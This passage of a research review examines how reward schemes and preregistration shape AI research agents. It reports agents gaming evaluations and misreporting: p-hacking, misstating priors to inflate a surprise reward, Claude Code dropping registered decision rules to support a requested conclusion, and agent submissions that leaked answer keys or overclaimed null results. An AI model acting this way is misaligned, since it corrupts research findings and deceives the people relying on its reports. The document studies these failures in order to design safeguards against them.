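Counting successes also ignores how much each success is worth. If a successful new activation function were worth 20 times as much as a successful change to the data, the average activation experiment would be worth 0.40 and the average data experiment 0.30, but an agent rewarded for the number of successes would learn to favor data experiments.

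Even with the right values, training never pushes the agent back toward the less rewarding kind, so the agent eventually stops proposing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this follows from maximising expected reward and would happen even with perfect exploration and unlimited data.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from rewarding a model for how well its ideas performed. Software turned each idea into code, ran it and returned the benchmark score. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, gives figures for one task, training a small language model to do mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round showed no upward trend. The model had converged on a few simple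 ideas, which is a serious failure if the aim is one breakthrough rather than many safe improvements.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) offers another interpretation, that the model gave up complex ideas because the software often failed to implement them. If so, the reward partly measured how easy an idea was to code, and software that was better at coding might reduce the problem.

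### The pull toward false positives

Real experiments sometimes give wrong results, and an agent can exploit this. Suppose each test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, and the agent can either run one fixed test or run 20 independent analyses and report any significant result.

| Kind of experiment | Hypotheses that are true | Positive results, one fixed test | Positive results, 20 analyses |
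|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30% | 27.5% | 75% |
| Activation functions | 2% | 6.5% | 65% |

An honest agent gains 21 percentage points by switching from activation functions to training data. An agent that starts p-hacking gains 58 points on activation functions and 47 on training data, so training reinforces p-hacking more strongly than good choices of hypothesis. P-hacking also shrinks the advantage of data experiments to 10 points, so the reward carries much less information about which hypotheses are good, which was the reason for using it.

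A developer could reward only findings that also pass one fixed test on fresh data. The p-hacking agent would then be rewarded for about 26% of its data experiments and 5% of its activation experiments, so its choice of hypothesis would again affect its reward. P-hacking would raise the reward rate on data experiments by only about 7 percentage points, mostly because repeated tries detect more of the true effects.

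Without such a check, rewards can select for error even when most researchers behave well. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes a hypothetical case in which ten teams test the same method, which looks promising but does not work. Eight get disappointing results, one gets a false positive by chance, and one tunes the method until it wins. A reward for positive results would reinforce only the last two.

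### Which results deserve attention

Economists have a different argument for treating results unequally, which starts from readers' limited attention. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, assume that a study is valuable if it improves a decision and that publishing it costs c, because it distracts readers from other work. Let μ be readers' best guess beforehand, σ their uncertainty, X the study's estimate and S its standard error. If readers' losses grow with the square of their error, the journal should publish when

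|X − μ| ≥ (1 + S²/σ²)√c.

Suppose readers expect label smoothing to make no difference, give or take 1 percentage point, and a study has a standard error of 0.5 points. With c = 0.25, the study deserves publication if it moves readers' best guess by at least half a point, which requires an estimate of at least 0.625 points in either direction. An estimate of 0.7 qualifies even though it isn't statistically significant. If readers had expected a gain of 1 point, an estimate of zero would also qualify. The rule favours surprising results, whether or not they are positive.

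The rule changes when readers can only accept or reject a programme. If they would reject it by default, the journal should publish only results good enough to change their minds.

Frankel and Kasy also show that any publication rule that depends on the estimate biases the published estimates. If a journal publishes only significant results and the true effect is zero, none of the published 95% confidence intervals contains the true effect. They also find that a precise null result can be worth publishing, even if it is unsurprising, when a noisier study is coming, because it keeps readers from overreacting to that study.

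Their ideal would be to publish everything. But if some gatekeeper has to direct attention, Frankel told the American Economic Association, "there actually is a benefit of highlighting the surprising studies". This argument is about what people should read. It doesn't settle how researchers should be rewarded, because the model leaves out their incentives.

### When researchers respond to the rule

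Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, add a researcher who runs a study only if the chance of publication covers its cost C, measured as a share of what a publication is worth. When readers expect no effect, the journal should publish if |X| is at least

t = min{(1 + S²/σ²)√c, |Φ⁻¹(C/2)|·√(S² + σ²)},

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The expression before the comma is Frankel and Kasy's cutoff. The one after it is the cutoff at which the researcher's chance of publication is exactly C. In the label-smoothing example, a cutoff of 0.625 gives the researcher a 58% chance. If the study costs 0.8, nobody will run it at that cutoff, so the journal has to lower the cutoff to about 0.28 and publish results that it would rather leave out.

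Researchers may also exaggerate their results. Suppose that publication is worth 1 to a researcher and that each percentage point of exaggeration does m of harm, for example to the researcher's reputation. With m = 2, a researcher would exaggerate by up to half a point to get published, so one who found 0.2 would report 0.625. Jagadeesan and Viviano would raise the cutoff and let the chance of publication climb gradually toward it, by m per point. If the new cutoff were 0.8, a result of 0.5 would have a 40% chance. Reporting it as 0.6 would raise the chance to 60%, but the harm of 0.2 would cancel the gain. The best rule still tolerates some exaggeration just below the new cutoff, where the true results deserve attention anyway.

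They reject publication based on the design alone because it would direct attention to results that change nobody's decision. But their formula comes close to that policy for some research agents. An agent has no career to lose, so m may be near zero unless someone audits the agent. The chance of publication could then barely rise with the result.

The model also compares a registered experiment, which costs C and can't be manipulated, with an equally precise study of existing data, which is free but can be manipulated. The registered experiment is better if the ordinary cutoff already covers its cost. If it is expensive, the journal must publish dull results to get anyone to run it, and may do better to accept studies that researchers can manipulate. In the example with C = 0.8, accepting those studies is certain to be better if researchers would exaggerate a result by less than about 0.16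 points to get it published.

This is a weak argument against making agents preregister, because writing the plan adds almost nothing to an agent's C. It applies mainly when the experiment itself is expensive and existing data could answer the question just as precisely.

As a compromise, Jagadeesan and Viviano propose a registry of unsurprising results that gives the researcher a reward R for each entry but takes up none of the readers' attention. If P is the chance of journal publication, the researcher will run the study when P + R(1 − P) is at least C, so R must be at least (C − P)/(1 − P). With P = 0.58 and C = 0.8, an entry must be worth about 53% of a publication. The formula printed in the paper gives more than twice the value of a publication, apparently because of an algebra mistake. Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, considers a similar division of labour, including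 separate journals for null results.

The registry lets surprising results get most of the attention without getting all of the reward. But Jagadeesan and Viviano leave manipulation out of this part of the model, and at R = 0.53 a researcher still gains 0.47 by making a dull result look surprising. Setting R at 1 would remove that motive by making the reward result-blind, and readers could still concentrate on the surprising results.

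### Paying for surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use surprise itself as the reward. Their system receives a dataset but no research question, and repeats four steps:

1. An agent proposes a hypothesis and an analysis that would test it.
2. The software asks a language model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. If k answers are yes, the prior belief is (1 + k)/32.
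3. The agent runs the analysis. The software shows the model the result and asks 30 more times. If k′ answers are yes, the new belief is (1 + k + k′)/62.
4. If the two beliefs fall on opposite sides of 0.5, the software counts a surprise and tends to explore related hypotheses next.

For example, 24 yeses before the analysis and 3 afterwards move the belief from 0.78 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise. Across 21 datasets, this method found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies did. People with advanced scientific degrees agreed that 67% of its surprises were surprising. When the reward was the model's own opinion of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, that share was between 11% and 21%.

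In a version from February 2026, the reward grows with the size of the shift in belief. This is nearly the opposite of a reward for accurate forecasts. If an experiment settles the question, an agent that said 90% and was wrong has a Brier penalty of 0.81 but a belief shift of 0.9. An honest agent with belief p expects a shift of 2p(1 − p), so the two rewards favour different experiments:

| Honest belief | Expected Brier reward | Expected shift in belief |
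|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A surprise reward therefore encourages experiments whose results nobody can predict, while a forecast reward discourages them. But a surprise reward also encourages the agent to misreport its prior. If the agent believes an effect has probability p but reports s, its expected reward is the expected shift, p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. For any p above one half, reporting s = 0 maximizes this reward. An agent that is 99% sure of an effect can raise its expected reward from 0.02 to 0.99 by claiming to believe the effect is impossible.

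AutoDiscovery doesn't train the model on this reward, so it creates no such incentive, but the model's priors can still leave out relevant findings. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system asks for each prior without showing the model what it has already discovered. The system counted about 85 surprises in 200 hypotheses this way. The count fell to about 53 when the model was first shown its most relevant earlier findings. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier findings already implied 25% to 30% of the surprises they reviewed.

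An agent can also be rewarded for inconclusive evidence. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues measured GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan at 0.96, then gave the model 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Balanced evidence should leave a belief unchanged, but the model's answers fell to 0.51. With the researchers' formula, the belief fell only to 0.74, which is still a shift of 0.22. Under the later reward, an agent could score well by running inconclusive tests of hypotheses the model firmly believes.

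Noise earns the agent even more reward when the model treats a false positive as certainly true. In the earlier example, only a quarter of the positive results for activation functions are true, even without p-hacking. A positive result should therefore raise the model's belief from 2% to about 25%. If the belief rises to 100% instead, the agent's reward is about four times too large.

This kind of overreaction seems to be common. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models on biological hypotheses and found that they changed their beliefs more than the outcomes justified. Training a small model on a proper scoring rule made its beliefs more reliable. When tested on choosing experiments, the trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model.

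That result suggests using the two rewards for different purposes. A developer could train one model to forecast accurately, use it to calculate how much an experiment should change its forecasts on average, and reward the research agent for that expected change. Because the software would compute the reward before the run, the agent couldn't raise it by faking a result.

### Results as information

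A compromise is to record every result, including null results, and show the agent this record as information, without rewarding it for any result.

Suppose the agent has run 50 experiments on training data, with 15 successes, and 50 on activation functions, with 1 success. Given this record, a model will predict a shift of about 0.42 from the next training data experiment and 0.04 from the next activation function experiment. A reward based on these predictions would steer the agent toward training data, as a reward for successes does, but the next experiment would earn the same reward whether it succeeded or failed. Si and colleagues found better training methods by putting earlier results in the prompt, which is some evidence that models can use such a record.

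Their search also shows how easily a result provided as information can become a reward. It prompted the model for new variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline, so an idea with a lucky score would have led to further experiments even though nobody trained the model on that score. Showing the agent a random sample of all past results avoids this, and the search also did that for part of each round.

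An agent that will propose more work later may still gain by falsifying the record. If it prefers to work on activation functions, three invented successes would make them look four times as promising. The developer could guard against this by having a separate agent run the experiments, or by judging each proposal only on results that other agents produced.

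## Do people and agents keep to what they registered?

Preregistration does little good if agents can depart from the plan in their final reports without saying so. Human scientists have registered studies for more than twenty years, and several teams have compared the published papers with the registrations. Most of the papers differ from the plan in some way, and the researchers often don't disclose it.

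### Switched outcomes and undisclosed changes

In a clinical trial, outcomes are the measurements researchers use to judge the treatment. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked the outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard that tells authors to report every registered outcome and declare any change, so the team counted a changed outcome as correct if the trial's authors disclosed the change. They found that 58 of the 67 trials broke the standard. Trial authors correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without disclosing the additions.

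These counts don't show whether the changes made the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that found eight earlier studies of this question. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours, so few ordinary readers are likely to do it.

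Psychologists have a similar record. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first articles in *Psychological Science* to earn a preregistration badge. They found 38 plans but could use only 27. For four of the others, they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and seven lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis. Of the 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 contained at least one change that the researchers hadn't fully disclosed, most often to the analysis (13 studies) or to the rules for excluding participants (12).

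Some changes in these papers were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and said so. But choosing whom to exclude after seeing the data is a standard way to p-hack, and a reader who saw only the badge would not have known that the rules had changed. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later used the same checklist and found that four manuscripts, 28% of a small sample, had followed their plans or disclosed every change, compared with 11% of Claesen and colleagues' 27 studies. Habits may be improving, but the samples are too small to be sure.

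### Whether registered studies find different things

An undisclosed change may be harmless, so it also matters whether registered studies are less biased overall. If preregistration restrains p-hacking, registered studies should report fewer positive results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same year. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116, and more of them included a power analysis (55% compared with 23%).

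Sceptics have stressed this comparison. In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (2026), Conway recalls wondering, partly because of it, whether psychology should drop the preregistration movement altogether. After reading the evidence that defenders sent in reply, Conway now grants preregistration a small role.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because van den Akker and colleagues had to measure the two groups differently. For the preregistered studies, they took one result for each registered hypothesis. For the others, they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones. This broader count may explain why their figure for the second group, 68%, is well below the 79% to 96% that most earlier surveys found for ordinary studies, and it could have hidden a real difference between the groups. Researchers who choose to preregister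 may also differ from those who don't.

In contrast, a more recent survey, *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, found that 81% of preregistered studies linking brain measures to psychological traits reported at least one significant association, compared with 97% of those that weren't preregistered. The two groups had similar sample sizes, but only 26 of the 515 studies were preregistered. The evidence for Registered Reports is much clearer.

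The main economics registry lets researchers attach a full analysis plan but doesn't require one, so weak and strong registration can be compared. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials. Of these, 44 had registered a full plan, 39 had registered without one, and the rest counted as unregistered. The researchers compared how many results fell just above and just below the threshold for significance. An excess just above it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that journals favoured significant results.

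Registration alone made no detectable difference, but among registered trials, the share of results just above the 5% threshold was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a full plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that, in trials with a full plan, a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one, compared with 2.09 times in trials registered without one.

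Bare registrations achieve so little partly because they can leave outcomes vague or omit them. Some named an outcome only as "female empowerment" or "business practices", which an economist could measure in dozens of ways. About a third of the estimates in registered articles used outcomes missing from the registration.

This is probably the best evidence from humans for detailed plans, but it is seriously limited because Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with full plans and unregistered trials. Plans were not assigned at random, so the trials with bare registrations may have been unusually prone to p-hacking, or different kinds of economist may choose each option.

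### Registering after the results are in

Some researchers register only once the study is under way or finished. By January 2020 economists had entered more than 2,165 trials in the American Economic Association's registry, but had registered only 1,153 of them in advance. Brodeur and colleagues count 83 articles as preregistered, but they include any trial registered before it ended. Only 29 articles qualify if registration must come before the trial begins.

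A time-stamp proves only when somebody filed a plan, so it can't rule out that they had already seen the data. Brodeur and colleagues filed their plan after collecting the test results but before recording which trials had been registered. They acknowledge that they can't prove they hadn't already analysed the data, and they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

*High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that 16 new findings held up in 86% of attempts to repeat them, and credited rigorous methods that included preregistration. Its authors included the head of the Center for Open Science and a member of Data Colada. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper stated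 that they had, and they had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist, describes the investigation of a retracted paper, for which she was a reviewer. The paper said that its pilot studies were preregistered, but she could find registrations for only a handful. Two peer reviewers had complained before publication about missing information on the pilots. The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that preregistration works, though it doesn't show that preregistration fails. The case also shows that even experts may accept a claim of preregistration without opening the files.

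Agents could do better here because their plans, code and logs are all machine-readable. Software can compare the plan with the report for every study, as Waks and Glocker's rule-based checker did, so nobody has to spend seven hours doing it by hand.

### Two coding agents and their plans

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested what agents do with plans that nobody enforces. They asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same survey data. Each agent did the task 20 times from scratch, each time writing a research design, carrying out its analyses and writing a conclusion.

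Claude Code ran an average of 53 analyses, although its designs implied only 20. Codex averaged 18, close to the 19 its designs implied, but individual runs ranged from 2 analyses to 58. In a sample of 20 human teams, each planned about 10 analyses and ran about 16.

These figures exaggerate how far Claude Code strayed from its plans. Alizadeh and colleagues calculated the planned number of analyses by multiplying the number of outcomes in each design by the number of immigration measures. This leaves out robustness checks, and Claude Code had planned many of them, such as repeating the analysis with one country removed at a time. Codex's shortest runs departed more clearly from its plans. Three of them delivered just two analyses each, although every design implied at least 14.

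Extra analyses do little harm if the agent has already said how it will draw a conclusion from them. Without such a rule, an agent with 53 estimates can easily find some that support whatever conclusion it prefers.

### Conclusions without a decision rule

Alizadeh and colleagues then ran the experiment mentioned at the start, in which they told both agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The agent whose conclusions changed was Claude Code:

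| Claude Code, 20 runs per instruction | Neutral instruction | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Runs that concluded in favour | 2 | 18 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 | 8 |
| Conclusions that cited a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |

A typical rule in the neutral runs was that at least four of the six survey questions had to show a significant negative effect. The data rarely meet a rule like that. Under the new instruction, Claude Code loosened the rule in only three runs. In one of them, it announced after the fact that 16 of 18 estimates in the predicted direction was enough, whether or not they were significant. Far more often, it left the rule out of the plan and then described mixed estimates as support for the hypothesis. It concluded in favour of the hypothesis in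 at least 10 of the 12 runs with no rule in the plan, compared with 2 of 9 runs under the neutral instruction.

Missing rules in the plans can't fully explain this, though. If 10 to 12 of the 18 favourable conclusions came from runs without a rule, the other 6 to 8 came from the eight runs that had one. Under the neutral instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached a favourable conclusion. Some of the eight may have had rules that were easier to meet, but most conclusions no longer mentioned a rule. Claude Code seems to have dropped its rules mainly when writing up the results, which means it failed to follow some plans as well as leaving rules out of others.

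Codex behaved differently. None of its neutral plans contained a decision rule, yet only three of those 20 runs concluded in favour, and the new instruction raised this to five. So the lack of a rule allows a biased conclusion but doesn't produce one by itself. Under the new instruction, three of Codex's plans included a rule. Codex also more often used rules that either of two measures of immigration could satisfy, which are easier to meet.

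The instruction openly asked for selective reporting, and the agents read it before writing their plans. A milder version told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. It raised favourable conclusions only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The experiment also covered only one question.

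Still, it suggests that the registration should contain the decision rule as code, and that software should run that code on the final estimates and print the verdict above the agent's own conclusion. An agent could then no longer drop the rule without anyone noticing, though it could still register a bad rule, as happened with the invented thresholds on AFS.

### Why a secret trial run defeats registration

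Readers of a registration assume that the researcher wrote it before knowing the result. This is reasonable for a clinical trial, because nobody can afford to run the whole trial in secret first. But an agent that tests prompts on a language model can run the experiment in seconds for a few cents, look at the result, and only then register.

Suppose an agent tries 20 prompts, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, and one of them does. The agent registers that prompt and runs the experiment again on the same model with the same inputs. Since the model will give much the same answers, the false effect will probably reappear. The registration is dated before the official run and the agent follows it exactly, but the result is still worthless. If the effect was only a chance pattern in the first set of inputs, a second run on new inputs would have shown it only 5% of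 the time.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how widely a researcher could search for a preferred result. Its example is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. The 2,430 simulated versions of an experiment on whether language models do this used different models, prompts and ways of handling outliers, and their results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as evidence that the effect is robust.

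The template in that paper relies on researchers to disclose such searches honestly, and launch software such as AFS can't detect a trial that someone runs elsewhere.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this for studies that use a language model to produce or label data. Nobody outside a developer can run a secret trial on a model that hasn't come out. Their protocol has four steps:

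1. The researcher develops the procedure on existing models, with as many trial runs as she likes.
2. She registers the prompts, settings, analysis and rules for invalid answers, along with a precise description of which future models will qualify.
3. She waits until the first qualifying model comes out.
4. She runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The description of qualifying models has to be exact enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researcher could skip an inconvenient model and wait for a more convenient one. The description might name the model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

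Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks that they knew had no effect to find. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, at a time when almost no reviewers had access to such tools. Labelling at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written counted as a false effect. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories in each pair. An unscrupulous researcher might want the second day to come out lower, as if a diet programme had started in between. Picking the second day at least 53% of the time counted as a false effect, because the true figure was about 50%.

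Researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a combination produced a false effect on one model, they checked the next model released.

| Test | False effects | Did not recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| First model released after their own registration, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

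The last row is included in the two rows above it. Thomas and colleagues followed their own protocol by registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. The one false effect that carried over appeared on the diaries and came from a setting that makes the model's answers more random.

In the diary task, the protocol seems mostly to have filtered out noise, and a fresh set of diaries could have done the same. A model guessing at random has about a 31% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times in 100. A false effect would therefore fail to recur 69% of the time by chance alone, which is close to the 73% observed. A one-sided test at the 5% level would have required 59 picks in 100, and only two of more than 180 usable combinations reached that. Neither effect recurred at that level on the next model, but two cases are weak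 evidence.

The peer reviews are more informative about biases that models share. Across all the models, about 12% of the usable combinations produced a false effect, but 26% of the false effects recurred on the next model. Four of the six that recurred came from prompts that gave the model ten reviews at once. But the largest false effect, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI, disappeared completely on the next model. The protocol therefore helps, but it will not catch a prompt that misleads many models in the same way.

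A dishonest researcher could also use past results to choose what to register. Thomas and colleagues tried registering whichever combination had given the largest false effect on the latest model, or had worked most often in the past. At least 60% of these false effects still failed to recur. Within each company's models, the figure was at least 50%, though some of those groups were very small. The protocol didn't seem to hide true effects. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in calories more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a rerun of the same model did.

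Waiting for a new model without registering wouldn't give the same protection, because the researcher could search for a misleading prompt once the model came out. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one combination that produced a false effect. The protocol also doesn't stop anyone from registering many prompts privately and publishing the one that works. Registries can limit this by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public.

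The median wait in the study was about ten days, which is short by human standards but long for an agent that can finish an experiment in minutes. Agents would probably wait only for their most important claims. Employees of an AI company might be able to try the next model before its release. An effect that fails to recur may have been a real property of the older model and not a mistake.

The protocol also doesn't apply to most other research, which doesn't use a language model to produce or label data. In general, the final test must use something the agent couldn't have examined when it registered, such as fresh random seeds.

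### An experiment on enforced registration

None of this evidence shows whether enforcing a plan changes what agents conclude. The human studies compare people who chose to register with people who didn't, Alizadeh and colleagues didn't enforce any plans, and AFS has never run the same questions with its gates switched off. A developer can test this by randomly assigning agents to work with or without enforcement, which is hard to do with scientists.

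A good experiment would give the same agent datasets in which the experimenters know the truth, half with no effect and half with an effect of known size. It would assign each run to one of four conditions:

- The agent writes no plan.
- The agent writes a plan, but nobody enforces it.
- The agent explores the data and then freezes a plan, which the software enforces.
- The agent freezes the plan before it receives any data, and the software enforces it.

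In the last two conditions, the software would apply the registered decision rule and print the verdict. Comparing these two would show how much damage secret trial runs do. In every condition, half the runs would get a neutral instruction and half would get a request for supporting results.

The main measure should be how often the agent's written conclusion is wrong, as judged by readers who don't know which condition it came from. If the measure were the software's verdict, enforcement would automatically look successful. The experimenters should also check how strict each registered rule is by applying it to many copies of the data, shuffled to remove any effect. For example, if a rule counts a hypothesis as supported when either of two independent tests is positive, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the rule will give a false positive about 10% of the time.

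If enforcement cut wrong conclusions from 90% to 60% under the biased instruction, 32 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% would take about 200 runs per group. With 16 groups of 200, the experiment would need 3,200 runs, slightly more than the 3,000 replays that Gunsilius and colleagues used to correct one finding about minimum wages.

If writing a plan were enough to make agents' wrong conclusions rarer, enforcement would add little. Developers would have good reason to build gates that enforce the registered rule if wrong conclusions became rarer only when software applied it. Someone would have to review the plans before the experiments began if agents responded to enforcement by registering rules that almost any data could satisfy.

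## Does equal credit for null results stop fabrication and overclaiming?

Equal credit for null results would remove an agent's main reason to get around a registered plan. Null results are common where equal credit has been tried, both among human scientists and in one large community of agents. There is much less evidence that equal credit made anyone more honest, and the agents still misread their null results.

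### Registered Reports and ordinary articles

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary articles. The data supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Chambers and Tzavella cite a count across several fields in which 60% of 296 hypotheses in Registered Reports had null results, about five times the usual rate.

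Honest testing alone could hardly produce a figure of 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of studies would support their hypotheses. Either journals leave out null results or researchers turn them into positive ones. Honest testing alone could produce the 44% figure if slightly over half of the hypotheses were true, assuming 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

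But selective publication could have produced the whole difference. Suppose 44% of all studies come out positive without any p-hacking, and journals publish every positive study but only one null study in 30. Then 96% of published articles would be positive. In that case, Registered Reports would have gotten more null results published without changing how anyone analyses data.

Chambers and Tzavella also suggest that authors may test riskier hypotheses when they know the journal will publish their study, and that the format may attract authors who were already careful.

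Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the comparison, found that 42 of 68 Registered Reports included a replication of earlier work, while none of the ordinary articles did. People often replicate findings that they doubt, so these Registered Reports may have tested riskier hypotheses. Among the Registered Reports, the data supported the hypothesis in 36% of the replications and 54% of the original studies, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since even 54% is far below the 96% for ordinary articles, replications can explain only a small part of the gap between Registered Reports and ordinary articles.

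O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible. The Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. The two groups of authors differed little in characteristics such as seniority and country, but these don't measure how careful a researcher is. Comparing Registered Reports and ordinary articles by the same people, as Chambers and Tzavella suggest, would be a better test.

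O'Mahony also found that articles with more positive findings tended to attract more citations, even among Registered Reports. The format guarantees publication, but researchers may still gain more attention from a positive result.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

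Unpublished null results probably don't explain this drop, because nearly all trials of this size get published. The researchers' own choices may have mattered, since 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to pick the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost the same share as before 2000.

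This is evidence about registration, not equal credit, since the registration rules didn't stop journals from preferring positive results. Kaplan and Irvin also say they can't show that registration caused the drop. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so a change in placebo use doesn't explain it. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials.

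The timing of registration is a further weakness. In the paper's list of trials, 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the register opened, so researchers must have registered many of them after the work had begun.

### A society of 936 agents

The fullest evidence on agents comes from the twelve-week trial mentioned at the start, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*. The trial began with one laboratory and grew to 35. According to Maier, about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or probed fairly small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. The agents also recorded the source output file for 1.92 million of the numbers in their papers.

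Maier lists equal credit among several good habits that appeared without anyone imposing them. Once null results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of all studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. The credit seems to have been recognition from other agents rather than a training reward. Citations are a form of recognition, so the equal citation rates may be part of the equal credit rather than an effect of it.

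The 22.6% share of positive results is encouraging, because an agent that ran 20 independent analyses of every question would report a positive result at least 64% of the time. But weak experiments can also produce a low share. If half of the hypotheses were true and the experiments had only 40% power, 22.5% of results would be positive. The trial also had no comparison group of laboratories where positive results earned more. The agents might have reported just as many null results in such a group, since Claude Code and Codex gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts in Asher and colleagues' test.

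In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours. Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the numbers were not invented, but recomputing them can't reveal a fault in the experiment that produced the files.

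Faults of that kind came to light in the final week, after one laboratory had founded a journal run by agents. When its reviewers stopped working because their computing credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
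- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The third fault comes close to fabrication, although it could have been a bug. A hundred seconds after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant. Equal credit did not prevent any of these faults, and the agents found them by reading code.

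The journal's regular reviewers, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. If such reviews determined an agent's credit, the agent would have little reason to disclose a weakness. Testing the criticisms with code was more informative. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms and 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones.

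### Null results presented as proof of no effect

The agents were much worse at interpreting their results than at checking their numbers. Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

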